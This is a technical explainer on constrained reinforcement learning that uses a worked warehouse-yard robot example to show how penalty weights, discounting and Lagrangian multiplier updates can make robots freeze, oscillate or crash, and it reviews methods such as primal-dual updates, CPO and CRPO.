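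Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 per step and the penalties for a crossing add up to 1. If the robot sets off 90 steps later, those penalties count for only 0.99⁹⁰ ≈ 0.4. The reward arrives at a fixed time, so the delay doesn't reduce it, and the best plan is to leave as late as possible. If the reward came on arrival, delay would shrink both the reward and the penalties, so a robot would do best to start at once if the reward outweighed the penalties. Rudin and colleagues countered the effect with a penalty of 1 for every step on which the robot moved at less than 0.1 metres per second while more than half a metre from its target.

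A robot that leaves late still does its job, but discounting can also keep a robot from leaving at all by lowering the threshold. If the collisions on the detour happen at the start and the reward of 4 comes 50 steps later, the reward is worth only 4 × 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 2.42 when the robot decides whether to leave. This lowers the threshold from 40 to about 24.

When the reward comes before the penalty, discounting instead encourages the agent to act. The Weights & Biases article *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent that earned points for building patterns on a grid and later destroyed most of them by accident. The experimenters kept the discount factor at 0.97 because, with a value near 1, the gain and the later loss would have counted about equally, and the agent would have had no reason to build.

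### Ending the run to stop the penalties

If a collision ends the run, an agent that is losing points can also stop the losses by crashing. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls this termination bias. When every step has a negative reward and the end of the run implicitly counts as zero, the agent tends to end the run as soon as it can, whether or not it has finished the task. Roy and colleagues make the same point about penalties and add that bonuses can lead an agent to prolong the run.

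Suppose the yard robot loses 0.05 points on every step until it delivers, a run lasts at most 200 steps, a collision ends the run, and the collision penalty λ is 5. Waiting out the run loses 10 points, but driving straight into a cart loses only about 5, so a robot that cannot yet deliver anything scores best by crashing. Raising λ above 10 helps here because crashing then loses more points than waiting. An engineer who lowers λ to get a frozen robot moving may therefore teach it to crash to end the run early.

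*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) gives two common remedies, a penalty for ending the run early and an "alive bonus" for every step on which it continues. A robot that stands still also collects the bonus, which is a drawback where freezing is a risk. If a bonus of 0.05 per step replaces the time penalty, waiting for 200 steps earns 10. If the run ends on delivery, the 20-step direct route earns 11 and the 50-step detour earns 6.5, before any collision penalty. The freezing threshold falls from 40 to 1.

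### How much penalty is too much?

Spoor and colleagues ran the largest study of this question, which also produced the return–cost curves described earlier. Of its 2,480 training runs, 2,000 were a sweep over fixed values of the weight λ. On all eight tasks, both return and cost fall as λ rises, except for small stretches on a box-pushing task and the hopping robot where return rises slightly.

An exact optimiser would have to produce falling curves. If π₁ is best at λ₁ and π₂ is best at a larger weight λ₂, each scores at least as high as the other at its own weight. Adding the two inequalities gives

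(λ₂ − λ₁)(J_c(π₂) − J_c(π₁)) ≤ 0

so the cost cannot rise with λ, and the return cannot rise either, or π₂ would already have won at λ₁. The exceptions must therefore come from imperfect training or from the smoothing of the curves, like the dent in the hopping robot's frontier.

At each update, the study's training code rescales the cost gradient to the same size as the reward gradient, then gives cost a share of λ/(1 + λ), where λ is the weight. A weight of 1 gives cost and reward equal shares, and a weight of 10 gives cost about 91%. Because these weights are not raw penalties, they can't be compared directly with those in the yard.

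The study also trained agents on each task with a fixed weight chosen to suit a particular cost limit. On the four navigation tasks, the limits were 10 and 25.

| Task | Return at limit 10 | Cost | Return at limit 25 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 5.80 | 8.49 | 23.80 | 25.48 |
| Press buttons | 0.28 | 11.39 | 3.79 | 14.11 |
| Push a box | 0.88 | 11.88 | 4.96 | 28.05 |
| Move in a circle | 43.42 | 3.91 | 45.16 | 4.75 |

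The tighter limit reduces the return by 76% on the goal task, 82% on the pushing task and 93% on the button task. The reduction is only 4% on the circle task, but both weights there brought the cost far below either limit, so that result is weak evidence of how much return is lost in meeting a limit of 10. Several of the other policies slightly exceeded their limits. Even so, the same change in the limit can leave one robot nearly useless and another almost unaffected, and no single penalty setting will be moderate for every task.

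Earlier experiments showed how narrow the useful range can be. In Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana (2017), in *OptLayer*, a simulated arm with two joints had to reach a target without touching an obstacle. It lost points in proportion to its distance from the target, gained 2 points for each step within three centimetres of it, and paid a penalty for a collision, which also ended the run. They tried four penalties, training for 15,000 runs each time and averaging over three seeds:

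- At 20, the arm never learned to avoid the obstacle. It did best by going quickly to the target for the bonus and possibly hitting the obstacle, which started a new run.
- At 100 and 200, it earned similar rewards, with half as many collisions at 200.
- At 1,000, it had fewer collisions but stayed near its starting position and ignored the targets.

Pham and colleagues write that staying near the start is the optimal strategy when the collision penalty is 1,000, but also that the penalty discourages exploration. The second explanation fits the numbers better. A run lasts 200 steps, so an arm that reached its target within 50 steps and stayed there would collect 2 × 150 = 300 points in bonuses. Ignoring discounting, an attempt would be worthwhile if fewer than about 23% of attempts ended in a collision, since 0.77 × 300 roughly equals 0.23 × 1,000. Some targets were out of reach, but for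 the rest a skilled arm could surely collide less often than that. The arm probably froze because it was still unskilled, as the yard robot does at λ = 10.

The grid searches of Roy and colleagues, described earlier, show that the range of workable weights is also narrow with several penalties at once. When the only requirement was to keep a marker in view, all seven weights met it and many of the agents still navigated well. Avoiding lava interfered far more with reaching the goal. When the agent had to do both, only two pairs of weights worked: 0.1 for looking with 2 for lava, and 0.25 for looking with 1 for lava. The lava weight was 20 times the looking weight in the first pair but four times in the second, so engineers cannot rely on a fixed ratio either. Replacing weights with limits does not remove the danger. In a later experiment by the same group, an agent satisfied five constraints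 but did nothing useful.

The change can also be abrupt. Weights & Biases report a sweep on a task in which an agent removes patterns from a grid and pays a penalty λ for disturbing others. The penalty made little difference when λ was below about 0.35. Above that, performance dropped quickly, and at slightly higher values side effects fell to nearly zero. One would expect a sudden jump from a linear penalty, as in the yard, where the robot switches from always taking the detour to always waiting as λ passes 40. However, at values of λ between the drop in performance and the drop in side effects, the agents performed worse without becoming safer. The inequality above shows that an exact optimiser would not do this, because a policy with less return and no less cost cannot be best at any positive weight. At those values, the penalty was apparently interfering with learning as well as shifting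 the best trade-off.

### Low return does not prove stillness

These sweeps alone cannot show that a robot stood still, because return and cost do not measure movement. On the button task at the tighter limit, the return of 0.28 looks like that of a frozen robot, but the cost of 11.39 means that the robot was still hitting things or being hit by them.

In the same study, an ant-like walking robot trained with a fixed penalty weight chosen for a cost limit of 25 had an average return of −2602 and a cost of only 0.52. It is more likely that training went badly wrong in some runs than that the robot learned to stand still. The task rewards forward movement, so a robot that stood still would hardly lose thousands of points, and the standard deviation across seeds was 6697. Lowering the penalty is the obvious fix for a frozen robot, but it may do nothing if training has become unstable.

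An agent can even score badly because it does too much. When the agents described by Weights & Biases had to create patterns instead of removing them, every one in the sweep scored worse overall than a dummy that took no actions. The dummy scored zero because it earned no reward and caused no side effects. The trained agents could get either a fairly high reward or few side effects, but not both, and their side effects outweighed their reward.

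### The freezing robot problem

Robotics has an older problem with a confusingly similar name. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) studied planners that steer robots through crowds. Once the surroundings become complicated enough, such a planner predicts people in every path forward and classifies every path as unsafe, so the robot stops. The paper called this the freezing robot problem, and it requires neither learning nor a large penalty.

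Better predictions alone cannot keep a robot from freezing in a dense crowd. Earlier work tried to sharpen them because predictions of each person's position spread more widely the further ahead a planner looks, until together they cover the whole room. But Trautman and Patel's conference slides (2020), *Real Time Crowd Navigation from First Principles of Probability Theory*, explain that even perfect predictions of where everyone will walk may leave the planner no gap wide enough. People get through such crowds because others make room for them as they approach. A planner that predicts the crowd as if the robot were not there misses the gap that would open.

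To keep the robot from freezing, Trautman and Krause propose predicting the robot and the people together, as parties who avoid one another. In their slides, Trautman and Patel reject the simpler assumption that people always give way to whatever path the robot picks, because it treats the robot as controlling the crowd and would make the robot aggressive and possibly dangerous.

In *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, Trautman (2013) tested the idea over 488 runs in a university dining hall at peak hours. The planner that ignored cooperation was unsafe on 63% of its 126 runs, compared with 19% of 108 for the best cooperative planner. All the planners failed consistently above about 0.8 people per square metre, a density at which human operators also found the robot extremely hard to steer. These percentages don't measure how often the robot stopped, but Trautman and Patel report that the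 planner without cooperation also halted frequently.

In the yard example, lowering the penalty is the wrong fix. Suppose λ = 20 and the planner predicts 0.9 collisions on the detour because it doesn't account for people stepping aside there. The true figure is still 0.1. Using the planner's predictions, the detour scores 4 − 18 = −14 and the direct route scores 10 − 20 = −10, so the robot waits, which scores 0. It starts moving only when λ drops below 10, and then it takes the direct route and causes one collision per crossing. With these predictions, no value of λ leads it to take the detour. If the engineer corrects the prediction to 0.1 and leaves λ at 20, the detour scores 2 and the robot takes it.

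*TASC* (2026) makes the same diagnosis, attributing freezing in dense crowds to planners that don't model how people make room. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) identifies a related cause, planning against the worst movement each obstacle could make. Such planning doesn't need an accurate forecast of behaviour, but in a crowd the worst cases can block every path.

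Predictions can also be too optimistic. Trautman and Patel tested a learned navigation policy on recordings of real pedestrians and found 17% of its runs unsafe, although its developers had observed no collisions in simulation. Trautman and Patel blame simulated people who give way too readily. An agent trained among such people would underestimate the cost of moving. If the simulated people never gave way, the agent would overestimate that cost and might freeze even with a modest penalty.

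A heavy penalty can also stop a planner. In *MPPI Planning with Gaussian-Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation*, Mundane (2026) simulated a robot in a corridor, using a planner that put a weight of a million on closeness to people's predicted positions and a thousand on getting to the goal. (The two quantities have different scales, so the weights alone do not show how unbalanced the penalties were.) The planner caused no collisions in 300 trials, but it ran out of time in 7% of trials with one pedestrian, 22% with four and 59% with seven. A simpler planner that did not account for people's future movement never ran out of time, but with seven pedestrians it collided in 82% of trials and reached the goal in 18%, compared with 41% for the heavily penalised planner.

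Mundane distinguishes this waiting from the freezing robot problem and attributes it to the weight placed on predicted risk, which an engineer could change without replacing the planner. That may well be right, but every trial used the same weights, so the experiment doesn't show how many timeouts a smaller weight would have prevented or how many collisions it would have caused.

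## How do primal-dual methods set the penalty, and how do they fail?

With the penalty weight fixed at λ = 50, the yard robot keeps waiting at the gate even though its cost is far below the limit d. Primal-dual methods instead adjust λ during training, raising it when the measured cost is above d and lowering it when the cost is below d. If the robot freezes and has no collisions, λ falls until crossing is worthwhile again. This correction works only if the cost can fall below d and the policy adapts quickly enough as λ changes. Otherwise, the same update can freeze the robot or ruin its training.

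### The Lagrangian and its saddle point

Primal-dual methods work on the *Lagrangian*, which is the penalised score from earlier plus λd:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

The algorithm looks for a policy that maximizes L and a multiplier λ that minimizes it. If a policy breaks the limit, L falls without bound as λ grows. If a policy meets the limit, L is lowest at λ = 0, where it equals the policy's return. The policy with the highest worst-case L therefore solves the constrained problem.

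That policy, π*, and an optimal multiplier, λ*, form a *saddle point*. For every policy π and every λ ≥ 0,

L(π, λ*) ≤ L(π*, λ*) ≤ L(π*, λ)

In the yard with d = 0.5, λ* is 6.67 and π* goes direct on 4/9 of crossings. At λ = 6.67, going direct, taking the detour and every mixture of the two have L = 6.67, while waiting has L = 3.33, so the left-hand inequality holds. The right-hand inequality holds because the 4/9 policy has a cost of exactly 0.5, which makes its L equal to 6.67 whatever λ is. Always going direct fails the right-hand inequality because its L drops to 5 at λ = 10, and always taking the detour fails it because its L drops to 4 at λ = 0. The saddle point therefore identifies the right policy, which λ* alone does not. For this reason, Ding and colleagues, in their work on last-iterate convergence, search for π* and λ* together.

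Setting λ = 0 in the right-hand inequality gives λ*(J_c(π*) − d) ≥ 0. But π* is feasible and λ* is not negative, so the same product cannot be positive either. Hence

λ*(J_c(π*) − d) = 0

This condition, called *complementary slackness*, requires either the cost to be exactly at the limit or the multiplier to be zero. If d were 2, the direct route's cost would be below the limit and λ* would be 0. A robot that waits at λ = 50 under a limit of 0.5 has zero cost, so the product is 50 × (0 − 0.5) = −25 instead of 0, and the robot has not reached a solution even if its learning curve is flat.

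### The multiplier update

For a fixed policy, L is a straight line in λ, so its lowest value is always at one end of the allowed range. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the result as bang-bang switching: the exact minimiser jumps from zero to the maximum as the cost crosses the limit, even when the cost estimates are perfect. Primal-dual methods therefore take a small step instead:

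λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c(π) − d))

Here η is the step size. Between steps, an ordinary learning algorithm improves the policy for the current λ.

To see where these steps lead, let D(λ) be the highest value of L that any policy achieves at a given λ. This is the *dual function*. In the yard with d = 0.5 it is the largest of three expressions:

- 10 − 0.5λ, for going direct
- 4 + 0.4λ, for taking the detour
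- 0.5λ, for waiting

Each line's slope equals d − J_c for that behaviour, so the update always moves λ downhill on D. The first two lines cross at λ = 6.67, where D reaches its minimum, also 6.67. Since D is a maximum of straight lines, it is convex, and any local minimum is global, however complicated the policies are. Finding the best policy for a given λ is much harder than minimising D over λ.

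### Why the lowest point gives the right return

For any λ ≥ 0, D(λ) is at least the best feasible return J_r*, because the best feasible policy contributes its return plus λ times any unused room below the limit. The *duality gap* is the amount by which the minimum of D exceeds J_r*. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* proves that this gap is zero when all rewards and costs are bounded and the problem is strictly feasible.

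The proof uses a general theorem that a strictly feasible problem has no duality gap if the best return is a concave function of the cost limit, meaning that the cost-return frontier has no dents. The frontier is concave because, for any two policies, a third policy takes each action in each state at the average of their frequencies, much as the coin-tossing robot does. Its cost and return are therefore also the averages of theirs.

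A neural network can only approximate an arbitrary policy. If the absolute differences between the action probabilities of the policy and its approximation add up to at most ε in every state, their discounted frequencies differ by at most ε/(1 − γ), or 100ε at γ = 0.99. The loss from using a sufficiently flexible network is therefore small. However, the theorem requires the best policy at each λ, and this bound does not guarantee that training finds the best network.

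### How large the multiplier has to be

Zero duality gap also yields a short proof of the multiplier bound given earlier. Ding and colleagues observe that D(λ*) must be at least the value of L for any strictly feasible policy π̄. Since D(λ*) = J_r*,

J_r* ≥ J_r(π̄) + λ*(d − J_c(π̄)), so λ* ≤ (J_r* − J_r(π̄)) / (d − J_c(π̄))

With waiting as π̄, the bound at d = 0.5 was 13.3, twice the true value. At d = 0.05, where the best return is 2, the bound is 2/0.05 = 40, which is exact. The bound is the slope of the straight line on the graph from π̄ to the best policy, and at d = 0.05 the frontier follows that line.

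The value 40 is also the freezing threshold, above which the robot does better by waiting. At d = 0.5, λ can be almost six times too large before the robot freezes. At d = 0.05, any overshoot freezes the robot.

Engineers who know little about the rewards can use a cruder bound. For rewards between 0 and 1 per step, Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, cap the multiplier at 2/(ξ(1 − γ)), where ξ is the margin by which some policy stays below the limit. They study agents that see only part of their surroundings and remember a fixed number of recent observations. Forgetting older observations introduces an error of up to δ into the estimated cost. Lowering the limit by δ compensates for this error, but the guaranteed margin shrinks from ξ to ξ − 2δ. With γ = 0.9, ξ = 1 and δ = 0.25, the short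 memory doubles the cap from 20 to 40, so the algorithm has to allow for much larger penalties.

The multiplier λ can also stay bounded throughout training, not just at the solution. *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (2026) proves a bound that does not grow with the number of training episodes. Once λ is large enough, any policy that scores well must have a cost below the limit, so the next update lowers λ. The proof uses expected costs instead of noisy samples, and it holds only if the policy keeps scoring well as λ changes.

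### Four direct crossings to five detours

Suppose the yard robot starts at λ = 0 with d = 0.5 and η = 0.1, and always adopts the best policy for the current λ. Each update raises λ by 0.05 if the robot goes direct and lowers it by 0.04 if it takes the detour. The robot goes direct for 133 updates, at twice the allowed cost, until λ reaches 6.65. It then repeats the following cycle.

| Update | λ before | Behaviour | λ after |
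|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.65 | direct | 6.70 |
| 2 | 6.70 | detour | 6.66 |
| 3 | 6.66 | direct | 6.71 |
| 4 | 6.71 | detour | 6.67 |
| 5 | 6.67 | detour | 6.63 |
| 6 | 6.63 | direct | 6.68 |
| 7 | 6.68 | detour | 6.64 |
| 8 | 6.64 | direct | 6.69 |
| 9 | 6.69 | detour | 6.65 |

Over the nine updates, the robot goes direct four times and takes the detour five times. Its average cost of 0.5 and average return of 6.67 match those of the solution, which mixes the two routes, but none of the nine policies mixes them. A smaller η would narrow the range of λ, but the robot would still switch completely from one route to the other. If training stops at a random update, there is a 4/9 chance of deploying a robot that always goes direct.

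The same alternation can keep an unskilled robot practising. If the direct route is closed, the clumsy robot from earlier, which averages 0.8 collisions and a return of 2 per attempted detour, gives up at a fixed λ of 10. With the update, λ falls while the robot waits and rises while it crosses, so λ hovers around 2.5, where waiting and crossing score equally. The average cost must equal the limit, d = 0.5, so the robot crosses on 5/8 of the updates and can keep learning. With d = 0.05, it would cross on only 1/16 of them.

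### Carrying the multiplier into deployment

State augmentation, a method from Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, keeps the alternation and treats λ as part of the state. During training, the agent learns the best behaviour for each of many λ values, without updating λ. After deployment, it continually updates λ from its own measured costs and acts on the current value.

They illustrate the need for this with an agent that moves among three regions. It must spend at least a third of its time in each of regions 1 and 2, and otherwise as much time as possible in region 0. From region 0 it has to move to one of the others, and from there it can stay or go back. Choosing each permitted move with probability 1/2 is optimal. But if the weights on regions 1 and 2 are both below 1, the agent scores highest by returning to region 0 whenever it can. If one weight is above 1 and larger than the other, the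 agent scores highest by staying in that region for good. If both are exactly 1, every policy scores the same, so the score can't identify the optimal one.

With the update running, the agent switches between these extremes and still spends the right share of its time in each region. The method's theorem assumes that a strictly feasible policy exists, signals are bounded, cost estimates are unbiased and the agent behaves optimally at every λ. Under these assumptions, the long-run averages meet every limit with probability one. The average reward is also within ηB²/2 of the best possible, where B bounds how far the signal in any one step can be from its limit. In the yard, counting each crossing as one step and using expected collisions, B is 0.5, so with η = 0.1 the robot loses at most 0.0125 in reward per crossing.

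In a larger test, an agent on a square plane had to spend 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. All 100 runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements. For the yard robot, λ would be a running tally of excess collisions. The robot would go direct when the tally was low and take the detour when it was high, so it wouldn't need to flip a coin. But it would have to keep measuring its collisions for as long as it worked in the yard.

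### Making the final policy the right one

Many proofs for primal-dual methods cover only averages over training. For example, Ding and colleagues show that the average shortfall in return and the average violation both shrink in proportion to 1/√T after T updates, regardless of the number of states. To use such a guarantee directly, an engineer must store every policy from training and draw one at random for each run. In *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out that this takes a lot of memory and that individual policies may violate the limit badly. Practitioners therefore tend to deploy the last policy, which the guarantee does not cover.

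One remedy is to change the problem slightly so that it has a single, stable solution. Ding and colleagues add a bonus for varied behaviour, with a small weight τ, and a term τλ²/2 that pulls the multiplier towards zero. They prove that the policy itself then converges at a known rate, with policy and multiplier changing at the same speed. In the yard, the bonus makes the robot mix the two routes when their scores are close, instead of switching completely. The extra term in λ adds a bias, because λ now settles where the cost exceeds the limit by τλ. With τ = 0.01 that excess is about 0.067, and the robot takes the direct route on 52% of crossings instead of 44%. Training with a limit of 0.433 would cancel the bias. Ding and colleagues also note that a suitably stricter constraint can leave the final policy with no violation.

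Lu and colleagues instead use an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a quadratic penalty. Near the limit, the method subtracts a further (β/2)(J_c − d)² from L. At λ = 6.67 and β = 10, going direct scores 5.42 and the detour 5.87, but the 4/9 mixture meets the limit exactly and still scores 6.67, so they no longer tie. However, the penalty depends on the policy's average cost, so the penalised reward changes whenever the policy does, which makes each round of training a harder problem. On a small grid, the method converged smoothly where an ordinary primal-dual method oscillated. On simulated robots, it did about as well as established methods. The proofs do not extend to neural networks.

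Newer convergence guarantees also require fewer episodes. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (Tran, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) extends the regularised approach to agents that must explore an unknown environment with very many states. For small problems, it reduces the number of episodes needed for accuracy ε from about ε⁻¹⁴ to about ε⁻⁶, so halving the error takes about 64 times as many episodes instead of about 16,000 times as many. Both increases are still far more than an engineer would accept, so these results are more useful for identifying stable algorithms than for predicting training times.

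### When the policy lags behind

So far, the yard robot has immediately adopted the best policy for each λ. A neural network needs many updates to learn that policy, and λ keeps changing in the meantime. When Calvo-Fullana and colleagues ran an ordinary primal-dual method on their three-region problem, one multiplier passed the switching point after about 382,000 rollouts, but the policy did not switch until about 390,000.

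Suppose the yard robot responds to λ 100 updates late. After λ passes 6.67, it keeps climbing to 11.67 before the robot switches to the detour, then falls to 2.67 before the robot switches back. The robot alternates between 180 updates going direct and 225 taking the detour. The ratio is still 4 to 5 and the average cost is still 0.5, but the cost is twice the limit for long stretches. If the lag exceeds about 670 updates, λ passes 40 and enters the range where waiting scores best.

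Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, found oscillation, or overshoot followed by slow settling, in most of the simulated robot tasks they tried. They explain that the update to λ adds up past violations, which makes it an integral controller, and a badly tuned integral controller typically oscillates with its output a quarter of a cycle behind the error. Their remedy, a PID controller, also reacts to the current violation and to its growth. Convergence proofs often avoid the problem by assuming that λ changes much more slowly than the policy, but Stooke and colleagues point out that training may then produce many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect.

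Raising η makes λ respond faster, and in their experiments this shrank the oscillations and eventually removed them. It also lowered the return, apparently because the penalty fluctuated wildly. The yard example shows how that can happen. With η = 100, one direct crossing raises λ from 0 to 50, so the robot waits, which brings λ back to 0. The robot therefore alternates between going direct and waiting, and is frozen half the time. Its average cost is exactly 0.5, but its average return is 5 instead of 6.67.

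The right η also depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten also multiplies λ* by ten, so at η = 0.1 the robot would take the direct route for about 1,330 updates instead of 133 before λ reached λ*.

A single multiplier gives costs the same weight everywhere in the yard. Some methods instead train a network that outputs a separate multiplier for each state, so the penalty can be high near a cart and low elsewhere. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* that using such a network worsens the oscillation. An overshoot in one state spreads to similar states, so safe places near a hazard can also receive heavy penalties, and later training can erase penalties that are still needed. The agent may then become too cautious in some places and careless in others.

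### When no policy meets the limit

In an infeasible problem, λ rises forever because no policy can bring the cost below the limit. Take the yard where waiting costs 0.08, and scale all costs by κ = 10. Waiting now costs 0.8, the detour 1 and the direct route 10, while the limit is still 0.5. The infeasibility test described earlier would reveal the problem at once, since 0.8 is the lowest achievable cost. Without that test, an engineer using η = 0.1 would see the following:

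- At λ = 0 the robot goes direct, and one update raises λ to 0.95.
- The detour then scores best. It exceeds the limit by 0.5, so λ rises by 0.05 per update and reaches 20 after another 381 updates.
- Above 20 the robot waits. It still exceeds the limit by 0.3, so λ goes on rising by 0.03 per update.

After a further 10,000 updates, λ is 320. The robot is frozen and still violates the limit. Switching from the detour to waiting reduced the excess from 0.5 to 0.3 but lost the entire return of 4, and neither behaviour met the limit. An engineer who knew that the limit could not be met might well have preferred the detour.

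Waiting contributes −0.3λ to the dual function D, so D falls without bound as λ grows. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) uses the general result that if the dual problem is unbounded, the original problem is infeasible. The same thing can happen in only part of an environment. *Joint Synthesis of Safety Certificate and Safe Control Policy* (2021) uses a separate multiplier for each state and shows that the optimal multiplier goes to infinity in states with no safe action, so the method clips the multiplier at a maximum.

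In a real training run, however, λ rises in the same way if a feasible policy exists and the agent has not found it.

### A limit of zero

With d = 0 the update becomes λ ← λ + ηJ_c, so λ never falls. In the original yard this does no lasting harm. The robot goes direct until λ passes 6.67, takes the detour until λ reaches 40, and then waits. Waiting is the only behaviour with no collisions, so it is the correct solution, and λ stays at 40.

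The penalty can stop learning when a safe and useful policy takes practice to learn. Suppose a robot's only route is over a footbridge. A skilled robot crosses with a return of 3 and no collisions, while a learner averages a return of 1 and 0.2 collisions. The learner's return minus its penalty is positive only while λ is below 5. With a cost limit of zero and η = 0.1, each update with the learner on the bridge raises λ by 0.02, so if λ starts at zero, the robot has 250 updates in which to improve. If it has not improved by then, it stops crossing and never resumes, because λ cannot fall. With a limit of 0.1, λ would fall by 0.01 on each update while the robot waited, and the robot would keep practising half the time.

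If random accidents cause even the best policy to average 0.04 collisions per run, the problem is infeasible at d = 0, and λ grows by at least 0.004 per update, reaching 40 within 10,000 updates. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) report in *SB-TRPO* that existing methods can struggle to be very safe under zero-cost limits without a substantial loss of task performance. They propose a policy update that requires only part of the possible cost reduction at each step.

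### Slow recovery after an overshoot

Even with a positive limit, λ falls slowly. Costs cannot be negative, so no update can lower λ by more than ηd. Suppose an unskilled robot averages one collision per crossing for the first 2,000 updates. With η = 0.1 and d = 0.5, λ reaches 100, and the robot freezes. While it waits, λ falls by 0.05 per update, so λ needs 1,200 updates to return to 40, where a skilled detour breaks even.

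A tighter limit makes this far more lopsided. At d = 0.05, λ rises by 0.095 per update when the robot goes direct and falls by 0.005 when it waits, so the climb from 40 to 100 takes about 630 updates and the return takes 12,000. An engineer who watches the robot for a few thousand updates could easily conclude that it has frozen permanently.

Lowering λ back to 40 may not be enough. If the robot is still as clumsy as in the earlier example, λ has to fall to 2.5 before attempting to cross is worthwhile, which takes 1,950 updates at d = 0.5. The policy also recovers slowly. In the earlier small model of freezing, the probability of crossing shrinks to about 1/(6t) after a time t in which each attempt scores −6. If attempts then begin to score +1, the model implies that the robot needs roughly another 6t to resume crossing regularly, because it attempts too few crossings to learn quickly that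 they have become worthwhile.

### An impossible constraint for 7.5 million steps

A very large λ can also make training fail. The algorithm estimates future penalised reward with a second network, the critic, and both the critic's targets and the changes to the policy grow with λ. Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019) ran into this problem in *Value constrained model-free continuous control* when they minimised control effort while requiring a minimum level of task success. An untrained agent cannot meet such a requirement, so λ grows from the start and can become large enough to make learning unstable.

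Roy and colleagues tested this effect by giving a simulated video game character an impossible constraint, never to touch the ground, for 7.5 million steps, and then a feasible one for the last 2.5 million. The impossible constraint stood in for a feasible one that takes the agent a long time to learn to satisfy. With ordinary multipliers, λ kept growing, the critic's error diverged and the agent's performance collapsed completely. With normalised multipliers, λ and the critic's error stayed bounded and training remained stable.

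*Normalisation* makes the weights on reward and costs add up to 1. For K constraints, Roy and colleagues set

λ_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(a₀) + exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The algorithm adjusts the numbers z_k, keeps a₀ constant, and gives the reward the remaining weight. With one constraint, this amounts to dividing the objective by 1 + λ, where λ is the ordinary multiplier. Bohez and colleagues had used a similar form, and Stooke and colleagues divide by 1 + λ to keep the policy's steps from becoming too large.

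Dividing every policy's score by the same number does not change which policy scores best, so in the infeasible yard a normalised robot still freezes once the ordinary λ would pass 20. At that point the reward has less than 5% of the total weight, and at λ = 320 it has about 0.3%. Normalisation therefore keeps training stable but does not prevent freezing. Roy and colleagues ran into this limitation and write that, with many constraints, the reward's weight can become too small for the agent to make progress on its main task while it is still looking for a feasible policy.

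## Do methods that remove violations first avoid freezing?

A multiplier adds up past violations, so a robot can stay frozen for thousands of updates after its collisions have stopped. Some algorithms carry no multiplier from one update to the next. They check the cost at each update and, if it is over the limit, reduce it before trying to improve reward. This usually avoids the long freeze when the cost limit is positive, but a limit of zero can cause another kind of freeze, because the cost may never fall low enough for the algorithm to start improving reward.

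### The best nearby policy that meets the limit

The best-known method of this kind is CPO, which Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Constrained Policy Optimization*. From the current policy π_k, it looks for a new policy π that does the following:

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d and D(π, π_k) ≤ δ

D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much the two policies' action probabilities differ, averaged over the states the agent visits. The policies within δ of the current policy form the *trust region*. CPO predicts their returns and costs from data that the current policy collected, and these predictions become unreliable for policies further from it. Solving the problem yields a multiplier, but CPO computes a new one at every update, so an overshoot doesn't carry over to the next update.

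Sometimes no policy in the trust region meets the cost limit. Let M be the largest cost reduction available there, according to CPO's linear estimate. If the current policy exceeds the limit by more than M (J_c(π_k) − d > M), CPO takes a *recovery step*, which ignores reward and reduces the estimated cost by M.

In the yard with d = 0.5, recovery does little harm. Suppose a robot goes direct on 80% of crossings, takes the detour on 10% and waits on 10%. Small cost-only steps lower its cost from 0.81 to 0.5. It then goes direct 48% of the time, takes the detour 24% and waits 28%. Its return falls from 8.4 to 5.7 because recovery shifts the robot towards waiting as readily as towards the detour. Once the limit is within reach, the updates also take reward into account again, and they replace the waiting with detours until the return approaches 6.67.

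Achiam and colleagues also bound the cost after an ordinary update:

J_c(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest amount by which the new policy's choice of actions changes the expected future cost in any one state. With the common settings δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the extra term is 1,400ε, which makes the bound too loose to be useful. The experiments are more encouraging. For an ant-like robot rewarded for running in a circle, a fixed penalty weight of 1 led to very high costs, and a weight of 5 produced policies that never learned to earn reward. CPO kept the cost close to the limit and still earned reward.

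Later tests at positive limits gave mostly similar results. *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used a cost limit of 25. On a task of driving to a goal, CPO's return was 19.98, close to the 21.28 of the paper's own method, though both methods slightly exceeded the limit. On a swimming task, CPO's return was only 39.49, compared with 147.43 for the paper's method. CPO's recovery step probably didn't cause this gap, because two other baselines without a cost-only recovery step scored 44.63 and 41.26.

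### Switching between reward and cost

*CRPO* (Xu, Liang and Lan, 2020) uses an even simpler rule. If the estimated cost is at most d + η, where η is a small tolerance, the algorithm takes one step to raise the return. Otherwise it takes one step to lower the cost. When there are several limits, it picks any one that the policy violates and takes a step to lower that cost.

The rule has no multiplier, but the ratio of cost steps to reward steps has the same effect. In the yard, each reward step pushes the policy towards the direct route in proportion to the difference in return, 6, and each cost step pushes it towards the detour in proportion to the difference in cost, 0.9. The mixture of routes can settle only if the algorithm takes 6/0.9 ≈ 6.67 cost steps for every reward step, which is also the value of the optimal multiplier.

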